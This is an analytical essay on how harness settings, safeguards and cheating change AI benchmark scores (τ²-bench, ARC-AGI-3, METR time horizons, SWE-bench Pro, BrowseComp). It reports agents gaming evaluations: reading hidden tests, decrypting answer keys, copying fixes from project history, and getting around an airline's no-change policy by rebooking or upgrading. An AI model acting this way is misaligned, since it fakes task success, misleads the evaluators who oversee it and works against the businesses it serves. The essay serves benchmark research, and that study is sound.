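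Product scores can also go out of date without any change to the model. Anthropic revised Fable 5's system card, its technical report on the model, after changing the safeguards for AI development so that they also passed requests to an Opus model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the later Claude Opus 5 passes on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 did. A score that includes the safeguards should therefore be reported with the test date and the fallback setting.

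For most readers, the product score is the more useful headline, because nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 without its safeguards. But someone tracking AI capabilities needs the other measure, because a developer could gain nearly 40 points on GPQA Diamond by loosening its filter, without changing the model.

### Helping a customer around the policy

Claude Opus 4.5 lost points on another benchmark, τ²-bench, for being too helpful. The benchmark, from the company Sierra, tests whether an agent can help simulated customers while following a business's policies. In its airline tasks, the policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the grading counts refusal as the correct response.

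Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes two ways the model got around this. In some runs it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the desired dates, on the theory that this wasn't a modification. In others it used a rule that let passengers change cabins. It upgraded the customer to a cabin where the policy allowed flight changes, and then changed the flight. It could also move the customer back down afterwards. The grader failed these runs.

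In its launch announcement, Anthropic counted the result in the model's favour. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes the company as writing that the benchmark "technically scored this as a failure" because the model's way of helping was unanticipated. Anthropic called the behaviour the kind of creative problem solving its customers valued, but added that finding ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

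The system card is more critical, describing the result as "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and noting the difference between following the letter of an instruction and following its spirit. It also advises against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies. Someone who read only the announcement would probably conclude that the grader had failed to credit a good answer, but the system card supports the view that the answer defeated the purpose of the policy.

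Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline tasks, sent the fixes to the benchmark's authors and reported both sets of scores.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 63.0% | 77.9% |

All three models scored higher, but Opus 4.5 gained the most, and its lead over Sonnet 4.5 grew from almost nothing to about 10 points. We can't attribute the whole rise to the loopholes, because the new version also fixed other faults in the tasks and the grading. Anthropic doesn't explain in the system card whether the corrected tasks close the loopholes or accept them as solutions. Closing them would reward the agent for refusing a change, while accepting them would reward it for finding a way to make the change. Anthropic also ran all the tests with a prompt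 it had extended to address Claude's known failures, so the scores aren't comparable with other models' scores under the standard prompt.

Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy explicitly ruled out any route to a modification. This is good evidence that the original policy was underspecified, because the model could follow the restriction once it was stated. It is much weaker evidence that the grader was wrong, because the clearer wording stated the intention the grader was already enforcing, and refusing is still correct under that wording.

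A satisfied customer doesn't show that the agent acted correctly, because the agent works for the airline. Suppose a basic economy ticket costs $150 and a changeable one costs $200. If the customer pays $50 to upgrade and keeps the better ticket, the airline has sold a changeable ticket at the normal price and may be happy with that. If the agent then moves the customer back to basic economy and refunds the $50, the customer has received for free the flexibility that other passengers pay for. The same model behaviour can therefore be good service or a breach of the agent's duty, depending on details that the customer has little reason to care about.

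A loophole can also hurt the customer. If a policy promises refunds within a week but doesn't define when the week begins, an agent could use that gap to reject a fair claim. This takes the same close reading of the rules, but few people would want a benchmark to reward it. Anyone who defends the upgrade because the policy technically allowed it has to defend this refusal too, or explain what else makes the upgrade acceptable.

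thezvi does defend the upgrade. He argues that a human agent would do the same, that agents had in fact done it for him, and that an airline that dislikes the result should fix its rule. In his view, the model should follow the spirit of the policy only if its instructions tell it to. This is a reasonable position when the policy expressly permits every step and the customer pays for the upgrade. It is harder to defend for cancelling and rebooking, which relies on giving a forbidden change another name.

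He also put the question to several models. Opus 4.5 leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline. If a language model grades these cases, the verdict may therefore depend on which model is used.

Someone has to decide what the airline tasks are meant to test. If they test whether an agent follows clear rules, Sierra should add the missing restriction and run every model again. If they test whether an agent can infer an employer's intention from an imperfect policy, the ambiguity belongs in the test and the score of zero may be fair, provided people who know the business agree on that intention. Accepting the upgrade as a correct answer would require evidence that the airline in the task would allow it. Sierra could supply that evidence by stating in the policy that a paid upgrade makes a ticket changeable and specifying whether the customer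 can downgrade later.

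## Changing the harness: the ARC-AGI-3 dispute

Sierra could settle the argument over its airline tasks by adding a sentence or two to the policy. Arguments about a harness are harder to settle because, even when the tasks and grader are sound, the evaluator has to decide what a model can remember from one step to the next. In 2026, that decision changed one model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

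ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, launched in March 2026. The games take place on a two-dimensional grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to try actions, watch what changes and work out what counts as winning.

The score depends on how efficiently the player acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first tested about 500 members of the public. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model that needs more actions is less efficient than that baseline, so trying every move until something works is a poor strategy even if it eventually succeeds. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

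Anyone can play the 25 public games. The official leaderboard uses a separate Semi-Private set. ARC Prize doesn't publish those games, but it has to send them to the companies whose models it tests.

### The two settings that OpenAI changed

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test, and its GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished the game Pokémon FireRed. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, traced much of the problem to the harness.

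Models like Sol write out their reasoning in text that the user doesn't see, then act. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so on its next turn Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning that had led to them.

Suppose a door in one of the games stays open only while a block rests on a switch. On move 12 the model pushes the block off the switch, sees the door close, works out why and plans to fetch a second block. If the harness then discards this reasoning, the model can still see on move 13 that it pushed the block and that the door closed. But unless it wrote the explanation in its notes, it has to work out the connection again, and it may reach a different conclusion. Retaining the reasoning keeps both the explanation and the plan available on move 13.

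The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, a method called rolling truncation. A model that had learned on move 3 what a button does could therefore lose the evidence later in the game. OpenAI replaced this with compaction, which summarizes a long history and lets the model continue from the summary. A summary can also lose details, but it can keep what the button does when the original messages no longer fit.

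With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI attributes part of the reduction in tokens to the model no longer interpreting the game from scratch on every turn. It reports only the combined gain, so readers can't tell how much each setting contributed. The 38.3% can't replace the official 7.8% because it is a score on the public games.

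OpenAI argues that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. The official harness therefore tested Sol in a condition that users of those products never encounter. OpenAI recommended comparing models with evaluations that use both settings. It also told developers to switch to its newer interface, the Responses API, which supports both. OpenAI would gain if people followed either recommendation, but neither setting gives the model any information about the games.

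### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, the same two changes OpenAI had made in July. ARC Prize published the score and cost at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

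| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Max** | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

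Headlines usually compare the best score in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these scores come from different effort levels. When effort is the same, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to more than 80 at low effort. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little.

In the bottom row, Astra's score rises from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. This is surprising because Astra should produce little or no private reasoning at that setting, which leaves the adapter little to preserve. The result suggests that much of the gain comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation, but this is a guess because ARC Prize doesn't report runs with only one of the two features.

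The adapter also saved money and time. ARC Prize found that adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every provider's model gets the same interface. The harness supplies all the information a player needs to solve each game, but the model must decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to succeed under these conditions. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize presents the Provider Adapter score as a separate measure of how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

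Using the same harness for every model doesn't make every condition equal. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, and every Astra run in the table cost more than that. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that if a model doesn't produce complete results, the remaining tasks count as wrong. If the limit had stopped another model's run early, that model would have lost points for a reason that didn't apply to Astra.

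### How 99.9% came to stand beside 7.8%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, included a benchmark table that listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness, and Sol's came from the Standard one. In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI said that it had changed two settings to better match real-world performance and that the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI did not mention in the footnote that the other models' scores came from a different harness.

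The comparison spread quickly. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage had set 99.9% beside 7.8% without the caveat. It gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

The difference between 7.8% and 99.9% is 92.1 points. Changing the model from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness accounts for 54.9 of them, and moving Astra to the adapter accounts for the other 37.2. About 40% of the apparent progress between the two models therefore came from the harness. This assumes that the Standard harness stayed the same between the two tests, which ARC Prize doesn't state. The row would have been consistent if OpenAI had used 62.7% for Astra or added a Provider Adapter score for Sol. The nearest available figure for Sol is the 38.3% from July, on a different set of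 games.

The choice of effort level also raised the headline score slightly. The 99.9% comes from high effort, and OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort level. TNW reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6%, which matches the adapter score at max effort.

A claim about human performance also appeared without its harness label. The announcement quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. That figure comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which neither the quotation nor ARC Prize's own opening summary mentions. A reader could easily assume that the 96% and the 62.7% score came from the same harness.

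### What ARC Prize changed afterwards

The Decoder reported that, at launch, the benchmark's official leaderboard covered only models without custom-built harnesses, all given the same system prompt. With the Astra results, ARC Prize announced that it would report both kinds of score on the leaderboard, each clearly labeled. By November 2026, it had described both harnesses in its testing policy and promised to report their results separately. The wording is only that ARC Prize "may" use the two conditions, so it could publish one score without the other. Extra tools such as code execution are off by default, and ARC Prize promises to disclose any it enables.

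The double reporting continued with later models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report from December, gives these scores:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 70.3% | 100% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 81.2% | Not given |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon are about 20 points apart in the Standard harness and 2.5 points apart with their adapters. The harness therefore also affects how well the benchmark separates strong models, because once several models score close to 100% with adapters, those scores can't show which is better at the games. The Standard scores can, and Fable 5.2 has the highest, which a reader who saw only the 100% score would not expect.

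### The case for each harness

A shared harness is valuable because it limits what can explain a difference in scores. If Astra runs with OpenAI's memory features and Gemini runs with Google's, the test compares each model combined with its provider's features. A higher score could come from a better model, a better way of summarizing or a provider that spent more effort on its adapter. Someone who wants to know which model learns faster in an unfamiliar setting needs to hold the last two constant.

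The Standard harness also lets people see part of how a model plays the game. ARC Prize published some of the notes Astra wrote for itself, including "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, that it is carrying nothing and which way it faces. Anyone can check such a note against the game, but ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. Deciding what will matter later is arguably part of learning a new game, so a harness that preserves everything automatically makes the test easier by removing part of what it is meant to measure.

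On the other hand, discarding private reasoning lowers the score of a model trained to rely on it more than that of a model that habitually writes good notes. Faisal's figures are consistent with this, since GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 30 points lower without its adapter and Gemini 4 Argon about 48 points lower. The Standard score then partly measures how well a model's training happens to fit ARC Prize's interface.

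OpenAI can also argue from the human baseline. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and AI models the same testing procedure as far as possible. The human testers could remember their plan from one move to the next. A person who had to replay each game from a list of past moves and a few notes would presumably need more actions too. On this view, retaining the model's reasoning brings the test closer to the one that people took. ARC Prize could reply that people used only their own memory, while the adapter is an addition to the model. But OpenAI trains Astra to work with retained reasoning, so it is hard to draw a clear line between the model and the addition.

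The argument from real use is strong for customers of ChatGPT and Codex, but those products change. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI said that repeated compaction can leave out details, and it introduced a new method for Codex in which the model keeps notes and can search its earlier conversation. OpenAI said this method would become the default for Astra within weeks. The adapter score therefore describes a configuration that OpenAI already planned to replace in Codex, one of the products it was meant to match. Developers who use Astra through other software may get neither method.

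OpenAI's two settings are a reasonable correction if the score is meant to show what a customer can get from the model. ARC Prize built the Standard harness to compare models, so the two settings don't make it wrong. The clearest fault was the row in the launch table that used one kind of score for Astra and the other for its competitors.

### The same split in coding benchmarks

Epoch AI reached a similar position from its work on SWE-bench Verified. It found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives these figures as percentage points and describes a chart in which the two models score from roughly 55% to 72% across three harnesses. Epoch AI runs 484 of the benchmark's tasks, so a difference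 of 11 points means that the same model fixes about 53 more bug reports in one harness than in another.

Prompts and sampling settings mattered much less on GPQA Diamond, where the model only has to answer a question. Epoch AI tried several combinations with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so the whole range could be due to chance.

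Epoch AI concludes that a standardized harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that finding out what the best systems can do requires using leading products such as Claude Code. It warns that customizing the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", or adjusting the setup until the score goes up. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, a nonprofit unrelated to the government's CAISI), takes the standardized approach. It uses one harness, Terminus-2, which gives every model a command line and no specialized tools.

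Even a standardized harness can change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. If it tested one model in January and another in March, both scores would come from "Epoch AI's harness", but comparing them would have the same problem as the row in OpenAI's launch table. The evaluator needs to rerun the older model or note that the harness changed between the two tests.

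The size of a harness effect on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its size on another. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that its Responses API improves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, features available through the same interface raised the score by 25 points. The difference makes sense if fixing most bugs takes less accumulated experience than playing an unfamiliar game.

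### General features and features built for the games

Providers that supply their own harnesses could include instructions for beating the benchmark. According to the technology blog Noqta, François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, would prohibit harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but permit "general-purpose API settings available to all API users", provided that developers report the settings and the cost. Rules for compiler benchmarks similarly bar optimizations that target the test programs.

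A feature's generality doesn't depend on whether every model can use it. The last two features in this table are invented.

| Harness feature | Does it help with unrelated work? | Can every model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Retaining private reasoning** | Yes, in most long tasks | Only if the provider supports it |
| **Summarizing long histories** | Yes, in most long tasks | Yes, but each provider's version differs |
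| **A prompt that says to try each action once on every new level** | Very little | Yes |
| **A hint that the door in one game needs two switches** | No | Yes |

If an evaluator gave every model the hint about the door, the comparison would be fair, but the benchmark would no longer test whether a model can work out the rules. Retaining private reasoning reveals nothing about a game, but it may not be available to every model on the same terms, which would make the comparison unfair.

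Testing a harness on games its designers have never seen is a good way to catch game-specific hints. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained a solution to the first game that didn't help with the second.

Astra's adapter does well on this test. Its gain appeared on Semi-Private games, which OpenAI could not openly study, and the two settings already existed in OpenAI's products. ARC Prize acknowledges that these games may leak over time because it sends them to outside companies, but a leak would not explain why the same model scored so much lower in the Standard harness.

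Testing on unseen games can't identify every feature that only helps on ARC-AGI-3, though. An instruction to try each action once per level would help on every ARC-AGI-3 game, including the unpublished ones, because they all share a format. It would do almost nothing on a spreadsheet task. To show that a feature is general, a developer has to test it on a different kind of task or point to a product that already uses it for other work.

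### The Strands result

Strands Agents, an open-source software development kit (SDK) for building AI agents, belongs in this middle ground. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with the SDK, and compares the result with the model's official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents is advertising its own product, and ARC Prize has not verified the score.

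The announcement doesn't name the set of games, but it mentions that the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", and the public set has 25 games. ARC Prize keeps the Semi-Private games to itself and runs the official tests on them. The result therefore almost certainly comes from the public games, while the 30.16% comes from the Semi-Private ones. Strands Agents changed both the harness and the games, so the 70-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone.

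It isn't clear which set is easier. ARC Prize's policy describes the public games as harder, which would make the Strands result more impressive. But in ARC Prize's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the official test (7.8%). The bigger concern is that the public games have been open to everyone since the launch, so developers can refine a harness on them, and models may have been trained on them.

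The harness works in a loop:

1. A program called the runner writes the current board to one text file and adds it to another that holds the history of the game.
2. Opus 5 searches the history, and can write and run its own Python programs to test ideas.
3. It saves a list of its next actions to a file.
4. The runner checks the list, plays the actions, records what happened and calls the model again when the list runs out.

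Strands Agents calls this "the same minimal harness" that developers use in their products. The general parts, such as running code and searching files, fit that description. But the runner comes from PRO-LONG, a research harness whose developers helped ARC Prize test ARC-AGI-3 early on, and the code expects the benchmark's own action names. A developer who installed the toolkit to automate invoices would not get this runner's way of storing boards and queuing moves. The announcement also describes large token savings, but those figures come from the PRO-LONG research, not this run.

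Letting a model write and run code changes what its score means. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG too, and saw it write programs that modelled a game, searched for a route and checked their predictions against the real board. A model can try thousands of moves in such a program and then play only the best ones. The score counts actions in the game, so moves tried in the program don't count. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize says that PRO-LONG results describe the combined performance of the model and its tools.

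The Strands result is still useful evidence that Opus 5 can do much better than its official score when it has a searchable history and a place to run code. TNW reports that the model also went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents published its code, so others can inspect the prompts and repeat the run.

ARC Prize sometimes verifies open-source entries by running them on the Semi-Private games, if they finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000. For ARC-AGI-3, it accepts a score only if the public and Semi-Private results differ by no more than 15 points. A harness with solutions to the 25 public games built in would probably fail that check. Running Opus 5 and Astra through the same Strands harness on the same games would then show how much of the 99.95% score depends on the model.

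## Scoring runs in which the model exploited the test

Giving a model a command line and files to search, as Strands Agents did, creates more opportunities for evaluation cheating, in which the model passes a test without doing the task. Stricter rules against cheating usually lower scores, so a developer that applies them to its own model invites less suspicion than one that adds a helpful line to a prompt. The evaluator still has to decide whether to count the affected runs as passes, count them as failures, discard them, or close the loophole and run the tasks again.

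### Four scores for the same model

Suppose a benchmark has 50 short tasks and 50 long ones. A model solves 45 of the short tasks properly. Of the long tasks, it solves 10, fails 10 and passes the other 30 by exploiting a loophole. If the loophole were closed, it would solve 6 of those 30.

| Choice | Tasks counted as solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Count as passes** | 45 + 10 + 30 = 85 of 100 | 85% |
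| **Count as failures** | 45 + 10 = 55 of 100 | 55% |
| **Discard** | 55 of 70 | 78.6% |
| **Close the loophole and rerun** | 55 + 6 = 61 of 100 | 61% |

The model gets credit for 24 tasks it can't do if the exploits count as passes, and loses credit for 6 it can do if they count as failures. The second method gives the lowest score that the model's real ability could justify.

Discarding the runs inflates the score here because it removes 30 long tasks and no short ones. Dropping the hard questions that a safety filter blocked would have the same effect. The evaluator could correct for this by averaging the success rates on short tasks (90%) and long tasks (50%), which gives 70%. That is still too high, because the model exploited the long tasks that it was least able to solve. It would solve only 20% of them properly, which the evaluator can't tell from the remaining runs.

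### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice had a far larger effect when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, measuring the model's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to how long the task takes a human expert. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

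METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any public model it had tested in the same type of harness. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained information about hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count as failures** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Discard** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count as successes** | Over 270 hours | Not given |

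METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting the same runs as successes makes the horizon about 24 times as long.

The horizon is so sensitive because it depends heavily on the longest tasks. If the model fails them, the curve falls to 50% within the range of lengths that the tasks cover well, but if it passes them, the curve doesn't reach 50% until far beyond that range. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

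METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out the figures of 71 and 270 hours. The 11.3-hour figure falls below that limit, but it depends on how much of the cheating METR caught and on the assumption that Sol could not have done the exploited tasks properly. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol might have got a different figure with other instructions.

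Counting cheating as failure is usually the cautious choice, because it can't give a model credit for work it didn't do. But it can be less cautious in a safety test, where a horizon that is too short could hide a dangerous ability. METR wanted to know whether Sol could automate AI research, so it relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

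### How often exploits succeed

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give the share of CAISI's logs in which a model succeeded by cheating.

| Benchmark | What the model did | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | Passed the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| **Cybench** (security puzzles) | Found answers online | 0.3% |
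| **CVE-Bench** (CAISI's internal version) | Disabled the target without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds because, although people confirmed every case, the AI-based tool that searched the logs may have missed others. The cases were also spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and all five passes without a real fix came from OpenAI's o4-mini, inflating its score by about one percentage point. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks.

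CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding such runs when they are rare and having a grader mark them as failures when they are common. That is sensible as long as the evaluator checks how common they are in each part of the benchmark. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench but 0.7% on HCAST. METR's time horizon tasks come partly from both sets, so the overall rate could be low even if discarding these runs would remove almost a third of the runs for one group of tasks.

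CAISI's logs also come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Luo and colleagues of Scale AI reviewed 3,810 passing runs by newer models on five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, they confirmed exploits in 24% of 49 matched tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for Claude Fable 5. The rate was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In many of these runs, the model found the original fix in the project's stored history, which may help explain how models passed so many SWE-bench Pro tasks that OpenAI's auditors judged broken.

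The rates were much lower for the next models, at 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. But Luo and colleagues did not give all the models the same access to project history and the internet, which may account for part of the drop. The rates also exclude tasks that a model failed, and a model that stops exploiting a task often fails it. This exclusion made little difference for Fable 5.1, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed in the comparison. None of these rates is directly comparable with CAISI's, because Luo and colleagues looked only at tasks the models had passed and counted a task if any passing attempt used an exploit.

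### Closing the loophole and running again

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the encrypted answer key online and decrypted it. In March 2026, Anthropic revised the model's scores after improved detection software caught unintended solutions that had been missed earlier.

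In the multi-agent configuration, the software flagged 11 problems. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those problems. The model still got 8 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have given 85.94%, and discarding them would have given 86.69%. The choice of method made a difference of less than one percentage point because the exploits affected fewer than 1% of the problems. Treating them all as failures would have penalized the model for 8 problems it could solve without the leaked sources.

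Anthropic handled the single-agent score differently. It marked three flagged answers wrong without running them again, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. This assumes the model would have failed all three on a rerun, whereas the other score's three-problem drop was measured. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so its results for the others may still include such answers. It disclosed all of this in the changelog, so readers can tell that the two corrections followed different rules.

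If a repair is incomplete, a model can still exploit the test in a rerun. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task that was repaired by removing the withheld material from the project's history. The recorded exploit no longer worked, so the task looked fixed. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and the model read it in one of seven new attempts. They therefore recommend running new attempts after every repair and checking any passes as strictly as the old ones.

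A repair can also make the task harder than its authors intended. In a task from Agents' Last Exam, models had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot from its 3D files, but three of them fetched a published description instead. Luo and colleagues cut off internet access and gave each model three new attempts. Fable 5 passed once and the others never did. Fable 5 had to write its own program for reading the files because it could no longer install the usual one. The missing program may partly explain the low pass rate, although the one success shows that the task is still possible.

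When Terminal-Bench's maintainers close a loophole in the grader, they require existing runs to be regraded but not repeated. This amounts to counting every exploited pass as a failure, even on tasks the model could have done properly.

### When looking something up is cheating

Copying an answer key is an easy case. Searching documentation and project history is harder to judge, because programmers do both every day.

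In the invented `average()` task, the project's history might explain why the neighbouring function `median()` returns 0 for an empty list. A model that reads this and follows the same convention is doing the task well. If the history also contains the later change that fixed `average()`, a model that copies it has skipped the work of fixing the bug. Both models used the same command on the same history, but only the explanation existed while the bug was still open. CAISI similarly asks whether the information would be available in the realistic setting that the benchmark imitates.

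This test works well for a bug that nobody has fixed yet, but less well for one that already has a fix, since a sensible programmer would look for that fix before writing another. Forbidding the search is still reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure the ability to write a fix, but the score then underestimates how useful the model is to someone who would be happy with a copied one.

Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), who work at the AI developer Poolside, describe in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* how hard it is to enforce the boundary with technical restrictions. Poolside's Laguna M.1 model jumped 20% on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend of training, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. The model had been finding solutions in the projects' history. After Poolside removed them, its agents searched for the projects on the code-hosting site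 GitHub. When Poolside tried blocking GitHub, the agents looked elsewhere on the web.

Blocking GitHub also hindered legitimate work, because the tests needed it to install software and the agents could learn from the source code of other libraries there. In one Terminal-Bench task about computer graphics, an agent found a small program that solved a similar problem on the website of the program's author, and drew on it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill, so they don't dismiss this as cheating.

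CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but it allows models to install packages and visit approved sites in its cybersecurity tests. Running offline makes the coding tests somewhat less realistic, but models in CAISI's logs used the internet most often to install software, which an evaluator can often do in advance. Poolside made a narrower repair by removing the leaked history from tasks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores only from the repaired tasks, and Poolside found no significant cheating when it checked those runs for the known exploits. It also sent its repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers, so competitors could run the same tasks.

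### What a written rule settles

Poolside also tried adding to the prompt a rule that began, "Do not cheat by using online solutions or hints specific to this task". In early tests, this reduced the cheating but did not end it. The rule also gave the model an explicit limit, which Adams and colleagues considered necessary for penalizing it fairly. This wording would probably allow the graphics program, because that program was not specific to the task.

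Without a rule on searching for answers, two models of equal ability can get different scores because one assumes it is allowed and the other assumes it isn't. A written rule prevents this only if the evaluator enforces it. Terminal-Bench announced that an AI judge would check every passing run on its leaderboard, and that developers could challenge the judge's findings. CAISI found that clearer rules also reduced false alarms when AI reviewers checked its transcripts.

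The rule should also cover attempts that fail. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations and found that every one tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1% of runs. If a model looks for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task itself, the pass is good evidence of its ability. The attempt is still worth reporting separately, because a customer may not want an agent that breaks rules when it gets stuck.

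Reviewers shouldn't rely on a model's own account to decide what happened. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose. It doesn't require a written admission, because that would favour models that reveal less of their reasoning. Its reviewers left 11 borderline cases out of the count but published them for others to judge.

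A rule announced after the runs affects models unevenly, partly because models exploit tests in different ways. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found 36 exploits by six models in tasks that involved training AI systems. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for 24, and in 22 of those the agent wrote training examples from the test questions. The GPT models accounted for four, and in three of those the agent repeated the same training with different random settings and kept the best result. A late rule against writing training examples from test questions would mainly hurt GLM and Kimi, while one against repeating the training and keeping the best result would mainly hurt the GPT models.

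Models also differ in how many tasks they could have solved under the rule. Suppose models A and B each looked up the answers to 20 tasks when no rule forbade it. If the prompt had included the rule, A would have solved 12 of them itself and B only 4. An evaluator who announces the rule afterwards and fails all 20 takes away 20 passes from each model, although A should have lost only 8 and B 16.

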